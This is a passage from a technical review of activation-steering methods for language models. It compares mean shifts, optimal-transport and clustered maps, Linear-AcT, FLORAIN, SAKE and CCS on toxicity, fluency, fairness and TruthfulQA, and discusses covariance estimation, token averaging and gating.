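The identity also suggests how to build a map that differs more from the mean shift. For this map, which he calls selective, Makarov fitted 32 clusters to about 30,000 single tokens per group, used a sharp plan, and made the kernel narrow enough that each token's shift depends mainly on its nearest clusters.

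He compared the maps with the mean shift in two ways, because a map that pushes harder usually reduces toxicity more but also makes the text less fluent. A comparison at equal strength can therefore favour the harder push. For a comparison at matched toxicity, he estimated the perplexity of the mean shift at the strength where it would be as effective as the other map. The table shows the differences from the mean shift on toxic prompts, with each map at strength 3:

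| Map | Toxicity at equal strength, Gemma | Toxicity at equal strength, Granite | Perplexity at matched toxicity, Gemma | Perplexity at matched toxicity, Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS, released settings | +2% | +1% | −1.4% | −0.3% |
| Selective, 32 clusters | −39% | −61% | −7.2% | −12.5% |
| Selective, 4 clusters | −31% | −18% | −2.9% | +1.9% |
| Nearly constant | −30% | −29% | −2.0% | −7.5% |

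The selective map with 32 clusters does better in both comparisons. The mean shift matches its toxicity only at a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite. At equal strength, however, the selective map's perplexity on Granite is 17% higher than the mean shift's.

The advantage appears only with strong steering. At strength 1, which applies the full transport map, the selective map leaves only 4% to 6% less toxicity than the mean shift, and the difference isn't significant. By strength 3, the edit goes well beyond matching the target group, so optimal transport no longer explains why it should work. By then the mean shift has also removed 76% to 85% of the toxicity. The gain on Granite holds up under other toxicity classifiers, but on Gemma it is only 9% under one of two and not significant under the other.

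The nearly constant map makes the result harder to interpret. It uses the same 32 clusters and the same kind of plan, but its kernel is so wide that every token receives almost the same push. This push differs from the difference of means because the map doesn't account for cluster sizes. It is slightly longer along the difference of means than the mean shift and points in a slightly different direction, and it leaves about 30% less toxicity. On Gemma, the selective map's toxicity is not significantly lower than the nearly constant map's, though its text is more fluent at matched toxicity. On Granite, the selective map leaves clearly less toxicity than the nearly constant map.

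The comparison still doesn't isolate the benefit of treating tokens differently, because the two maps differ in both the kernel and the use of cluster sizes. Testing one vector equal to the selective map's average push would help settle the question, but Makarov didn't do this. Along the difference of means, the selective map pushes toxic words 1% to 6% harder than the mean shift does, and function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less, so it doesn't mainly target toxic words.

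### Moving a map to a quantized model

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the activations, so a map fitted to the original model might not suit the quantized one. Makarov tested an 8-bit format (INT8) and a 4-bit format (NF4). The 4-bit format had more effect, raising the toxicity of the unsteered Granite by 12%. It also shifted the difference of means by about 11% to 13%, and did the same to the average push of clustered maps that had a wide kernel and used cluster sizes.

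Maps fitted at full precision still worked on quantized models. With both quantization formats, the selective map removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity at strength 3 and kept its advantage over the mean shift. On the 4-bit models, Makarov also compared these transferred maps with maps refitted to the quantized activations. Toxicity did not differ significantly between the two for the mean shift, CHaRS or the selective map. The uncertainty intervals allow for transfer increasing toxicity, but by at most 14% of the toxicity that remains after the mean shift.

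The nearly constant map did worse after refitting in four of six comparisons. This may be chance, because each map was refitted only once and maps that ignore cluster sizes are unstable. Changing only the random starting point of k-means can change their average push by 12% to 29%, even at full precision.

### What extra clusters cost

Splitting the data leaves fewer points for each estimate. With 416 source prompts and 15 clusters, each centre is the average of about 28 activations, and its sampling error is nearly four times that of the overall mean unless the clusters are much tighter than the whole group. That is far too few points to estimate a full covariance for each cluster. Using single tokens gives far more points, but tokens from the same text are not independent.

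A mean shift requires choosing a layer, a strength and a pooling rule. A clustered map also requires choosing the number of clusters, the strength of the entropic term, the width of the kernel and whether to use cluster sizes. Poor choices can give much worse results than using no clusters. With the entropic setting from the CHaRS code, the selective map reduced the text to repeated fragments at strength 3. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite, compared with about 0.9 for the mean shift. This failure does not show up in toxicity scores, because broken text also scores as less toxic.

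The opening example suggests how this can happen. A completely blurred plan sends both halves of the source to the target mean, 0, so their shifts become 0.80 and −0.80. At strength 1, both halves land around 0, where the target has no points. At strength 3, they swap sides and land around 1.60 and −1.60. The identity does not prevent this, because the shifts still average to zero.

Choosing the settings fairly requires separate validation data, because trying many combinations on the test prompts favours the method with the most settings. This problem affects both CHaRS and Makarov, who chose his maps partly from pilot runs on the prompts he later used for evaluation. Repeating the test on a second model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

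Computing time is a smaller problem. On Qwen2.5-7B, CHaRS took 5.34 seconds to answer a batch of 100 prompts, compared with 5.31 for a mean shift. The kernel method doesn't require choosing clusters, but it must store all its reference activations and compare each token with them. For 256 references with 4,096 coordinates, one step takes about 2.1 million multiplications, an eighth of what a full matrix needs. Abdullaev and colleagues tried to shrink the reference set with an approximation based on 64 activations. The approximation did better on two of the behaviours, but jailbreak success fell from 96% to 22% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 94% to 3% on Llama-3.1-8B.

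## Does matching the spread improve results?

Matching the covariance as well as the mean has most clearly improved results for classifiers trained on the edited activations. The gains in generated text are less certain, because an edit that matches more of the target group's statistics usually also moves the activations further.

### Occupations, neighbours and dialects

In 2024, Singh and colleagues tested the mean shift and the mean-and-covariance map on short biographies. They wanted a classifier that predicts occupations equally well for men and women. They took one activation per biography from BERT, GPT-2 or Llama2-7b. Each activation had 768 coordinates, after compression in the case of Llama2-7b. A small neural network predicted each person's gender from the activation with 96.8% accuracy, and they moved the activations it classified as male towards the female group. They then trained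 a new linear classifier of occupations on the resulting activations.

The table shows the gap in true positive rate between men and women, combined over the 28 occupations, with the classifier's accuracy in brackets:

| Model | Unedited | LEACE | Mean shift | Mean-and-covariance map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
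| Llama2-7b | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.133 (79.5%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

The mean-and-covariance map left the smallest gap on every model. On Llama2-7b, the mean shift barely reduced the gap, while matching the covariance as well cut it by 41%. On GPT-2, the mean shift alone achieved about three quarters of the reduction. Matching the covariance lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points compared with the mean shift.

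Equal means stop a linear classifier from predicting gender better than a constant does, but true positive rates can still differ between men and women. The true positive rate depends on how often scores pass a threshold, which the spread also affects. Suppose the classifier answers "nurse" when a score exceeds 0. Nurses' scores are Gaussian with mean 1 for both sexes, but the standard deviation is 1 for women and 2 for men. The classifier then recognises 84% of the female nurses and 69% of the male nurses. Giving the men's scores the women's standard deviation would close the gap. The real map can't guarantee this, because it matches all men to all women, not male nurses to female nurses.

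A stronger mean shift would probably not have done as well. The means are equal at strength 1, and shifting further makes them differ again, which gives the classifier a new way to tell men from women.

Singh and colleagues also checked whether the edited activations still clustered by gender. For each of 1,000 random biographies, they counted how many of the nearest neighbours, measured by the angle between activations, had the same gender. After the mean-and-covariance map, about 52% of the nearest 128 did, a lower share than after the mean shift. Two random biographies have the same gender with probability 0.52² + 0.48², or 50.1%, slightly below the 52% that Singh and colleagues treat as chance because 52% of the biographies are of men. The map therefore removed nearly all of the clustering at this scale, but perhaps not all.

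In a test on dialects, matching the covariance made little difference. The data were tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with sentiment labels based on emojis. Both dialects and both sentiments were equally common, but the researchers varied the share of African-American English tweets with a positive label, so that a classifier could use dialect as a clue to sentiment. The higher that share, the larger the gap in true positive rate between the dialects. Moving the Standard American English activations towards the African-American English ones removed this dependence, and the mean shift did so about as well as the full map. This is probably because skewed labels make the difference between the dialects' means a useful clue, and a mean shift removes that difference.

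The edits lowered accuracy only from 75.9% to 75.1% when the labels were balanced, but accuracy fell to 63.5% when 95% of the African-American English tweets were positive. Some loss is unavoidable in such data, because dialect alone predicts the right label 95% of the time and the edit removes that information.

These tests are weak evidence about how matching affects generated text. If the map shrinks activations along a direction that carries information about occupations, a classifier can learn during training to give that direction more weight, but the later layers of a language model have fixed weights and can't adapt. Also, as with erasure, making two groups look alike doesn't necessarily change what a model writes.

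### Toxicity in GPT-2's text

Singh and colleagues did test generated text too, using GPT-2 large and the 10,000 non-toxic prompts described earlier. They fitted both maps to online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not:

| Edit | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of the output | Distinct words per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 25% | 24.66 | 0.58 |
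| Mean shift | 0.33 | 16% | 28.00 | 0.58 |
| Mean-and-covariance map | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 | 0.54 |

Matching the covariance removed more toxicity than the mean shift, but it raised perplexity by 6.0 points instead of 3.3 and made the vocabulary slightly less varied. Neither edit was as good as the best existing methods. DExperts, which combines the model's predictions with those of separately trained models, had already reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.21 at a perplexity of 27.15. However, the two edits need no further training and no gradients while the model generates text.

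### Equal strength and equal effect

This comparison uses both maps at full strength, but they don't change the activations by the same amount. The mean-and-covariance map always moves the source group at least as far as the mean shift does. In the two-dimensional example, the average squared change was 4.42 for the mean-and-covariance map and 4 for the mean shift.

A larger edit to the activations usually lowers toxicity and raises perplexity, so the GPT-2 result could come from the size of the edit rather than from the better match.

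Comparing the two methods at equal effect, as Makarov did for clustered maps, would separate these explanations. It would be enough to weaken the mean-and-covariance map by mixing the original activation with the edited one until toxicity rose to its level under the mean shift, and then compare the two methods' perplexity.

A rough estimate from the published scores suggests that matching the covariance brings no benefit over the mean shift. The estimate assumes that toxicity and perplexity both change in proportion to strength. At 60% strength, the mean-and-covariance map would bring the average highest toxicity to 0.33, the same as the mean shift, with a perplexity of 28.3, compared with 28.0 for the mean shift. At 56% strength, it would match the mean shift's share of prompts with a toxic continuation, with a perplexity of 28.1.

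The estimate may be too simple for real models. When Rodríguez and colleagues used Linear-AcT to add concepts, perplexity rose quickly beyond full strength. If perplexity also rises faster at high strengths in GPT-2, a weakened mean-and-covariance map would do better than the estimate. We can't determine this from scores at only one strength per map.

### Rescaling each coordinate

Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT offer a cleaner comparison for generated text, though only for spread within single coordinates, because they differ only in whether they rescale each coordinate. Rodríguez and colleagues compared them on RealToxicityPrompts, with these results at strength 1:

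| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations, classifier (%) | Toxic continuations, judge model (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity of the output | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17 | 13.42 | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean-AcT | 0.54 | 4.10 | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 4.14 | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80 | 15.00 | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
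| Llama3-8B | Mean-AcT | 1.38 | 5.60 | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7 |
| Llama3-8B | Linear-AcT | 1.35 | 6.68 | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5 |

The two edits leave almost the same toxicity as measured by the classifier, so their side effects can be compared at nearly equal effect. On Gemma2-2B, rescaling raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.81, compared with 0.23 without it, and brought no benefit. On Llama3-8B, the side effects were about equal, and the judge model, another language model asked whether each continuation was toxic, flagged slightly more continuations with Linear-AcT.

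The test is too coarse to detect a small benefit. A toxicity of 0.54% means five or six toxic continuations out of 1,000, and the scores varied between runs by 0.44 points for Mean-AcT and 0.21 for Linear-AcT. Both edits removed most of the toxicity the test could measure.

On TruthfulQA, Linear-AcT did slightly better than Mean-AcT. On Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT raised the MC1 score from 21.05% to 25.07%, and Linear-AcT raised it to 26.00%. The difference, about eight of the 817 questions, is larger than the variation between runs, but Linear-AcT also lost about a third of a point more on MMLU. On Llama3-8B, Mean-AcT scored 32.88% on MC1 and Linear-AcT scored 33.22%, a difference of three questions, which is within the variation between runs. On MC2, Linear-AcT led by 1.5 points on Gemma2-2B and 0.5 on Llama3-8B. Shifting the mean alone produced 81% of Linear-AcT's MC1 gain on Gemma2-2B and 96%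 on Llama3-8B.

The earlier test with seven concepts shows that comparing methods at equal strength can mislead. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1 and Mean-AcT at about 2.5, so comparing them at 1 would have favoured Linear-AcT. Rodríguez and colleagues take the difference as a sign that a mean shift approximates the transport map less well. That may be true of the activations, but an edit that needs a higher strength isn't necessarily worse. In their own results, adding a vector based on a classifier's weights matched Linear-AcT in both the presence of the concept and perplexity, at a strength of about 5. Linear-AcT's advantage here is that its best strength is predictable, so users don't have to search for it.

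The later LinEAS study gives no further evidence on slopes alone, because it changes how all the maps are trained.

### A region instead of a match

Jiang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, compare both of Singh's maps with an edit that uses the covariance in another way. They call it FLORAIN. It estimates the mean and covariance of activations for desirable answers and draws an ellipsoid around them. It then trains an edit to bring activations inside. If d is the edited activation's Mahalanobis distance from the centre and √ρ is the ellipsoid's radius in the same units, the penalty is

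(d − √ρ)² if d is greater than √ρ, and 0 otherwise.

The edit itself isn't affine. It has the form

a → (I + L(a)Rᵀ)a + s,

where R is a fixed matrix with few columns, s is a fixed vector, and the matrix L(a) depends on the activation a through a curved function. Different activations can therefore receive different matrices.

FLORAIN isn't designed to match the spread. It applies no penalty to activations inside the ellipsoid, so for a single ellipsoid, an edit that sent every activation to the centre would have zero penalty even though it removed all the variation.

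On GPT-2 large, FLORAIN and the mean shift had almost the same perplexity (28.11 and 28.00), but FLORAIN lowered average highest toxicity to 0.27, while the mean shift left it at 0.33. The mean-and-covariance map, which matches the covariance exactly, reduced toxicity about as much as FLORAIN. Its average highest toxicity was slightly higher (0.29 against 0.27), and slightly fewer prompts had a toxic continuation (9% against 10%). But its perplexity was 2.6 points higher, so it did more damage to the model's fluency.

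That doesn't show which part of FLORAIN helped. Its edit is trained and nonlinear, and acts on the attention heads of one layer, while Singh's maps act on the last hidden layer. The scores for both of Singh's maps are also identical to those published in 2024, so Jiang and colleagues probably copied them rather than rerunning the maps. Any change in Perspective API or the prompts between the two studies would then affect the comparison.

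The FLORAIN paper compares the method on TruthfulQA with inference-time intervention, prompts containing examples, and fine-tuned models, but not with Singh's maps. On Llama-7B, FLORAIN raised MC1 from 25.58% to 31.76%, while inference-time intervention reached 27.78%.

### Editing a fact with the full map

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean-and-covariance map itself to change facts a model has learned. Its examples concern the name of the US president. A good edit should change the model's answers to paraphrases of the question and to questions that depend on that name, such as who the president's son is.

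For each fact, they collect sentences that the edit should affect, either from another language model or from human experts. They run each sentence through the model and keep the last hidden activation of the last token as a source point. For the target point, they prefix the sentence with an instruction that makes the unedited model give the new answer. They then fit the map to the means and covariances of the two groups of points. When the model runs, it applies the map only if the prompt lies within a chosen distance of the centre of the source group.

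The SAKE paper tests its method on GPT2-XL and Llama 2-7b. According to its summary, SAKE generalises better than existing methods to questions that follow from the new fact, and it holds up better in long or sceptical conversations. The paper compares SAKE with two methods that change the model's weights, a variant of one of them adapted to logical implications, and a form of activation addition that adds the difference between one source prompt and one target prompt. None of these is a mean shift fitted to the same sentences as SAKE. Outperforming activation addition doesn't show that matching the covariance helped, because SAKE also uses many more texts.

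The comparison would be worth making, because there is a reason to expect a mean shift to struggle here. The activation that SAKE edits goes straight to the model's output matrix. That matrix gives each word in the vocabulary a score uᵀh, where h is the activation and u is a vector for that word. A mean shift changes the score by

uᵀ(μ_T − μ_S),

which is the same for every prompt. The new president's name would get the same bonus whether the prompt asked about the president or about his son. With an affine map Wh + b, the change is

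uᵀ[(W − I)h + b],

which depends on the prompt's own activation. The extra matrix could therefore help the model give different new answers to different questions. For toxicity this matters less, since the same words are unwanted after most prompts.

Still, the map's formula doesn't ensure the right answer for each prompt, because it uses only the groups' means and covariances. Each source sentence has a matching target sentence, and a linear regression from each source activation to its matching target activation would use these pairs.

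### Using covariance to choose one direction

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (October 2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, get large gains in generated text without matching covariances. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), adds a single vector at one layer and uses covariances only to choose its direction.

CCS addresses a weakness in the difference of means. The earlier argument that other features average out holds only if they are equally common in both groups. If a concept's texts mostly share a topic, for example, the difference contains that topic too.

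It needs texts for several concepts. Let μ_G be the average of all the groups' means, and let δ be the target group's mean minus μ_G. For each group, the method computes a scatter matrix, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its activations h. This equals the group's covariance plus δδᵀ for that group, so it is large in directions in which the group varies or lies far from the common centre. CCS then forms

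A = S_t − r × (average scatter of the other groups),

where S_t is the target's scatter and r sets how strongly the other groups count. It takes the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues and keeps only the part of δ that lies in the space they span.

For example, suppose the first coordinate tracks the concept and the second tracks the topic. Suppose also that the target's texts share a topic, so that δ is (1, 1). If the target's covariance is the identity, its scatter has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The other groups vary widely in topic, and their average scatter has rows (1, 0) and (0, 4.75). With r = 1, A has rows (1, 1) and (1, −2.75), and its leading eigenvector points along (4, 1). With k = 1, CCS projects δ onto this eigenvector, which gives (1.18, 0.29). The topic component is now a quarter as large as the concept component, whereas the two were equal in δ.

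The filter can also remove part of the concept, if the other groups vary a lot in that direction.

#### A planted topic

To check that the filter works as intended, Xenos and colleagues planted a misleading topic in the training texts. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which models must work a theme, such as words related to fishing, into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the theme, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating makes the score low.

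They sorted the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its texts from one topic. Without the filter, steering along δ scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed set. CCS scored 0.543 with the skewed set, which is 88% of its score with the natural mix. Removing the planted direction by hand, which requires topic labels, scored 0.583.

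The vectors are consistent with the same explanation. The cosine similarity between the planted topic's direction and the unfiltered vector was 0.849, so the two were closely aligned. For CCS, the similarity was 0.071.

The test didn't include Linear-AcT or any other map that matches the spread. Such a map wouldn't solve this problem, because it also moves the group's average by the full difference of means, including the part that comes from the topic.

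#### Comparison with Linear-AcT

In the main comparison, CCS scored higher than every other activation edit on three models and four benchmarks. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B. The TruthfulQA score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, and the scores for personality traits and emotions run from 0 to 100:

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
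|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| CCS | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Linear-AcT did no better than the difference of means on this model. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, it did better on personality (82.9 against 75.2, and 81.6 against 77.2) and worse on emotion (50.0 against 58.6, and 50.9 against 61.9). Rescaling therefore brought no consistent benefit, although this comparison is less clean than the one between Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT, because Linear-AcT edited several layers and the difference of means edited only one.

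CCS has more information than either, since it also uses texts about other concepts. In a separate test, applying its filter to an ordinary difference of means raised AxBench scores by 0.28 to 0.36 on the three models. People also preferred CCS's answers. When 23 raters scored 296 answers without knowing which method had produced them, CCS averaged 1.01 and the runner-up, Linear-AcT, scored no more than 0.66.

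#### Choosing strengths fairly

These methods can't be meaningfully compared at the same strength, because strength doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. For CCS and the difference of means, Xenos and colleagues define a strength of 0.5 as adding a vector half as long as the activation. For Linear-AcT, 0.5 means halfway between the original and the transported activation. They therefore tried strengths from 0 to 1 for each method and used the best. For personality and emotion, they counted only strengths at which fluency and relevance to the task both scored at least 85 out of 100.

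This comes close to a comparison at equal damage, but the ranking depends on how much damage is acceptable. The table gives the average increase in personality scores over the unedited models for three minimum levels of quality:

| Method | At least 50 | At least 85 | At least 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 24% | 18% | 18% |
| Linear-AcT | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| CCS | 37% | 29% | 17% |

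With the strictest requirement, CCS performs worse than Linear-AcT, whose gains hardly depend on how strict the requirement is. Reporting only one score per method, even at the method's best steering strength, would not show this.

Linear-AcT also preserved fluency better than the difference of means in long conversations. The researchers ran 30 conversations of 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, using strengths chosen for the first turn. With the difference of means, the share of replies that were at least passably fluent fell from 65% in the early turns to 13% in the last ones, as the model began to repeat itself. With Linear-AcT it fell only from 83% to 76%, and with CCS from 98% to 83%. CCS also kept the concept in nearly every reply, while the share of Linear-AcT replies with the concept fell from 66% to 59%.

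Linear-AcT may have kept the text more fluent than the difference of means did because it rescales activations, but the limit on its strength may also explain the result. At the limit of 1, Linear-AcT moves activations onto the target group and no further, while the difference of means can add a vector as long as the activation itself. Running Mean-AcT on the same conversations would show how much the rescaling contributes.

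## Does a fitted map still hold where it is applied?

The formulas for the mean shift and the mean-and-covariance map use the true means and covariances of the two groups. In practice, researchers estimate these from a sample of texts, then apply the map to activations that differ from the sample because they come from single tokens in the middle of sentences and may belong to either group. The mean shift still works despite most of these differences, but maps that also rescale activations can fail badly.

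### Too few texts for a covariance matrix

The covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far more than a thousand texts can determine. The activations from those texts vary in at most 999 directions around their mean, so the estimated variance in the other 3,097 is zero. The inverse square root in the formula, Σ_S^−½, therefore doesn't exist.

One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes each covariance with the identity matrix:

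Σ → (1 − ε)Σ + εI.

Flamary and colleagues used this shrinkage with ε = 10⁻⁶ on images. A ridge term adds a multiple of the identity without scaling Σ down, and it has nearly the same effect when ε is small.

A tiny ε makes the formula computable but not safe. Suppose the two covariances have the same axes, so that the map has a separate slope along each axis. The table gives the slope for two pairs of estimated variances:

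| ε | Source variance 4, target variance 1 | Source variance 0, target variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The zero variance is usually due to the small sample, so new source activations will vary in that direction. With ε = 10⁻⁶, an activation that differs from the source mean by 1 in that direction lands 1,000 away from the target mean. A larger ε prevents this but matches the covariance less closely. With ε = 0.5, the source variance of 4 becomes 1.6 instead of 1. At ε = 1, both covariances are the identity, and the map is the mean shift.

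Singh (2025) adds a ridge term only to Σ_S, which causes a different problem if the target sample is also small. With 1,000 target texts, W has rank at most 999. The map then discards whatever an activation contains in the remaining 3,097 dimensions.

Another remedy is to reduce the number of coordinates. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions in which activations vary most, and Singh and colleagues kept 768 of them for Llama2-7b. The biography collection has about 500 texts for each of these coordinates, enough for a reasonable estimate of the covariance. The other 3,328 directions didn't matter because the occupation classifier used only the compressed activations. But a language model needs all 4,096 coordinates to continue generating text, so a researcher would have to add the discarded part back, and its covariance would stay unmatched. The groups may also differ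 in directions with less variance, which this method discards.

The problem remains even with more texts than coordinates. If a group has a true variance of 1 in every direction and the sample has four times as many activations as coordinates, the estimated variances still range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Two groups with identical covariances would then appear to differ, and the map would rescale activations unnecessarily.

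### How fast the error falls

Flamary and colleagues proved how quickly the estimated map approaches the true one. Let T be the true map, T̂ the estimate, n_S and n_T the numbers of source and target samples, and n the smaller of the two. Define the effective rank r of a covariance matrix as its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue. This equals the number of coordinates if every direction has the same variance, and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. For any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) − 1/n_S,

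average of ‖T(h) − T̂(h)‖ ≤ constant × √r_S × max(√(r_S/n_S), √(r_T/n_T), √(t/n), t/n),

where the average is over the source distribution.

The error falls as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of sample texts, so halving it takes four times as many texts. This is fast for a transport problem. For general nonlinear maps in d dimensions, the best possible error falls only as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many texts.

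The theorem holds when the samples are independent, neither distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and all the eigenvalues of both covariances lie between two fixed positive limits. There must also be at least as many source samples as coordinates. Most steering studies don't meet this last condition, because they use hundreds of texts and thousands of coordinates.

Flamary and colleagues call the rate dimension-free because its exponent doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, but the size of the error still does, through the effective rank. If every variance is at least a tenth of the largest, the effective rank is at least a tenth of the number of coordinates. When the groups have similar effective ranks and sample sizes, the error bound relative to the typical length of a source deviation is proportional to √(r/n), where r is the effective rank and n is the sample size. With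 4,096 equal variances, and a constant of 1 for illustration, getting this relative bound down to 10% would take about 410,000 texts.

The bound also does not show how fast the error grows as the smallest variance approaches zero. The limits on the eigenvalues exclude that case, even though the inverse magnifies errors most there.

In simulations with Gaussian data in 2, 10 and 100 dimensions, the error fell at the predicted rate. Flamary and colleagues also tested 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with blurred images as the target group. The general map had large errors with fewer than 784 images per group and followed the predicted rate only with about 1,000 or more. A map restricted to edits that treat every part of an image alike, as a blur does, reached the predicted rate with little more than 10 images.

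Linear-AcT also restricts its map, treating each coordinate separately, which is why a few hundred texts can be enough to fit it. But while the blur belonged to the restricted family of maps, there is no similar guarantee that two groups of activations differ only one coordinate at a time.

### Averaging over tokens distorts the spread

The bound applies to new activations from the same distribution as the sample. Rodríguez and colleagues fit Linear-AcT to activations averaged over each text's tokens but use it to edit the activations of single tokens, which have a different distribution.

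Consider one coordinate, and suppose that it has mean μ and variance σ² at every token. If a text's m tokens are independent, their average still has mean μ, but its variance is

(σ² + … + σ²)/m² = σ²/m.

Now suppose single tokens have the same standard deviation σ in both groups, but source texts have 25 tokens and target texts have 100. The per-text averages then have standard deviations of σ/5 and σ/10, so the fitted slope is 0.5, although the correct slope for single tokens is 1. During generation, the map would halve every token's deviation from the mean and leave only a quarter of the variance. The difference in length would also wrongly multiply the whole matrix W in the mean-and-covariance map by √(25/100) = 0.5.

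The mean shift avoids this error because averaging preserves the mean, at least when a text's length is unrelated to its activations.

Real tokens in a text are not independent. If any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

The fitted slope in the example, which should be 1, is 0.82 when ρ = 0.05 and 0.95 when ρ = 0.2. Correlation between tokens thus weakens the effect of length, but a difference in correlation between the groups creates an error even when the lengths are equal. Suppose all texts have 25 tokens and single tokens have variance 1 in both groups, but ρ is 0.2 in the source and 0.05 in the target, perhaps because the source texts cover more varied topics. The averages then have variances of 0.232 and 0.088, and the fitted slope is 0.62 instead of 1.

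This may be part of why Linear-AcT reduced toxicity no more than Mean-AcT in the tests by Rodríguez and colleagues. Refitting the slopes to single tokens would test this.

Singh and colleagues avoid averaging by using the last token of each comment, but they edit the activation at every generation step, usually in the middle of a sentence. In the last hidden layer, an activation determines the next token, and what follows a finished comment is different from what follows half a sentence. They suggest this mismatch may be why their edits didn't match the best existing toxicity scores. The mismatch could affect the difference of means as well as the covariances.

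Their biography test had neither problem. They fitted the map on activations from the same position and the same kind of text as the activations they edited, and they had plenty of texts. The clearest success for covariance matching therefore came under unusually favourable conditions.

### Guessing which group an activation belongs to

In theory, both maps edit source activations and leave target activations unchanged. But activations aren't labeled as source or target while a model generates text, so a gate has to predict which group each one belongs to.

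For the biographies, Singh and colleagues used a small neural network as the gate. For toxicity, they edit the activations closer to the source mean than to the target mean, and they found that this worked better than a classifier. Writing out the two squared distances shows that the nearest-mean rule is itself a linear classifier. It edits h when

(μ_T − μ_S)ᵀ(h − (μ_S + μ_T)/2) < 0.

In the two-dimensional example, where the means are (0, 0) and (2, 0), this gate edits every point whose first coordinate is below 1. It misses 16% of the source group and wrongly edits 16% of the target group. A gated mean shift therefore moves the source mean only to (1.68, 0) and the target mean to (2.32, 0). The means still differ by 0.63, so a linear classifier can again beat a constant prediction. The gate also separates nearby points. For example, (0.9, 0) moves to (2.9, 0), while (1.1, 0) stays where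 it is.

#### Editing an activation that needed no edit

The two maps have different effects on target activations that are edited by mistake. In the example, a mean shift moves the target mean from (2, 0) to (4, 0) and doesn't change the group's shape. The mean-and-covariance map moves the mean to (3.79, 0.89), also an overshoot of 2, and reshapes the group a second time, raising the correlation between the coordinates from 0.8 to 0.98.

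The difference is greater for activations unlike either group. A mean shift changes every activation by the same amount. The mean-and-covariance map changes h by

(μ_T − μ_S) + (W − I)(h − μ_S),

which can grow without limit as h moves away from the source mean. The distance limit used by Scialanga and colleagues and the observed-range rule in Linear-AcT both reduce this risk.

Singh and colleagues tested the importance of the gate by removing it. They measured perplexity both on GPT-2 large's own output and on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with little toxic language:

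| Edit | Activations edited | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of the output | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.39 | 25% | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Mean shift | Nearer the source mean | 0.33 | 16% | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| Mean-and-covariance map | Nearer the source mean | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean shift | All | 0.28 | 11% | 32.4 | 23.65 |
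| Mean-and-covariance map | All | 0.17 | 3% | 36.44 | 54.0 |

Without the gate, the mean-and-covariance map had the lowest average toxicity of any method compared, but it more than doubled perplexity on WikiText-2. The main results omit this version for that reason. The mean shift without a gate raised perplexity by only about one point. This difference fits the formula above, since WikiText-2's encyclopedia articles differ a lot from the online comments used to estimate the means and covariances. Errors in the estimated covariances may also have contributed.

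The ungated mean shift also did about as well as the gated mean-and-covariance map. Its toxicity was nearly the same, and its perplexity was slightly higher on the output and slightly lower on WikiText-2. So on GPT-2, editing more activations with the simpler map worked about as well as matching the covariance.

### Edits that account for later layers

Linear-AcT accounts for the effect of early edits on later layers by fitting its maps in layer order. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) instead predict how each edit will propagate through the rest of the model.

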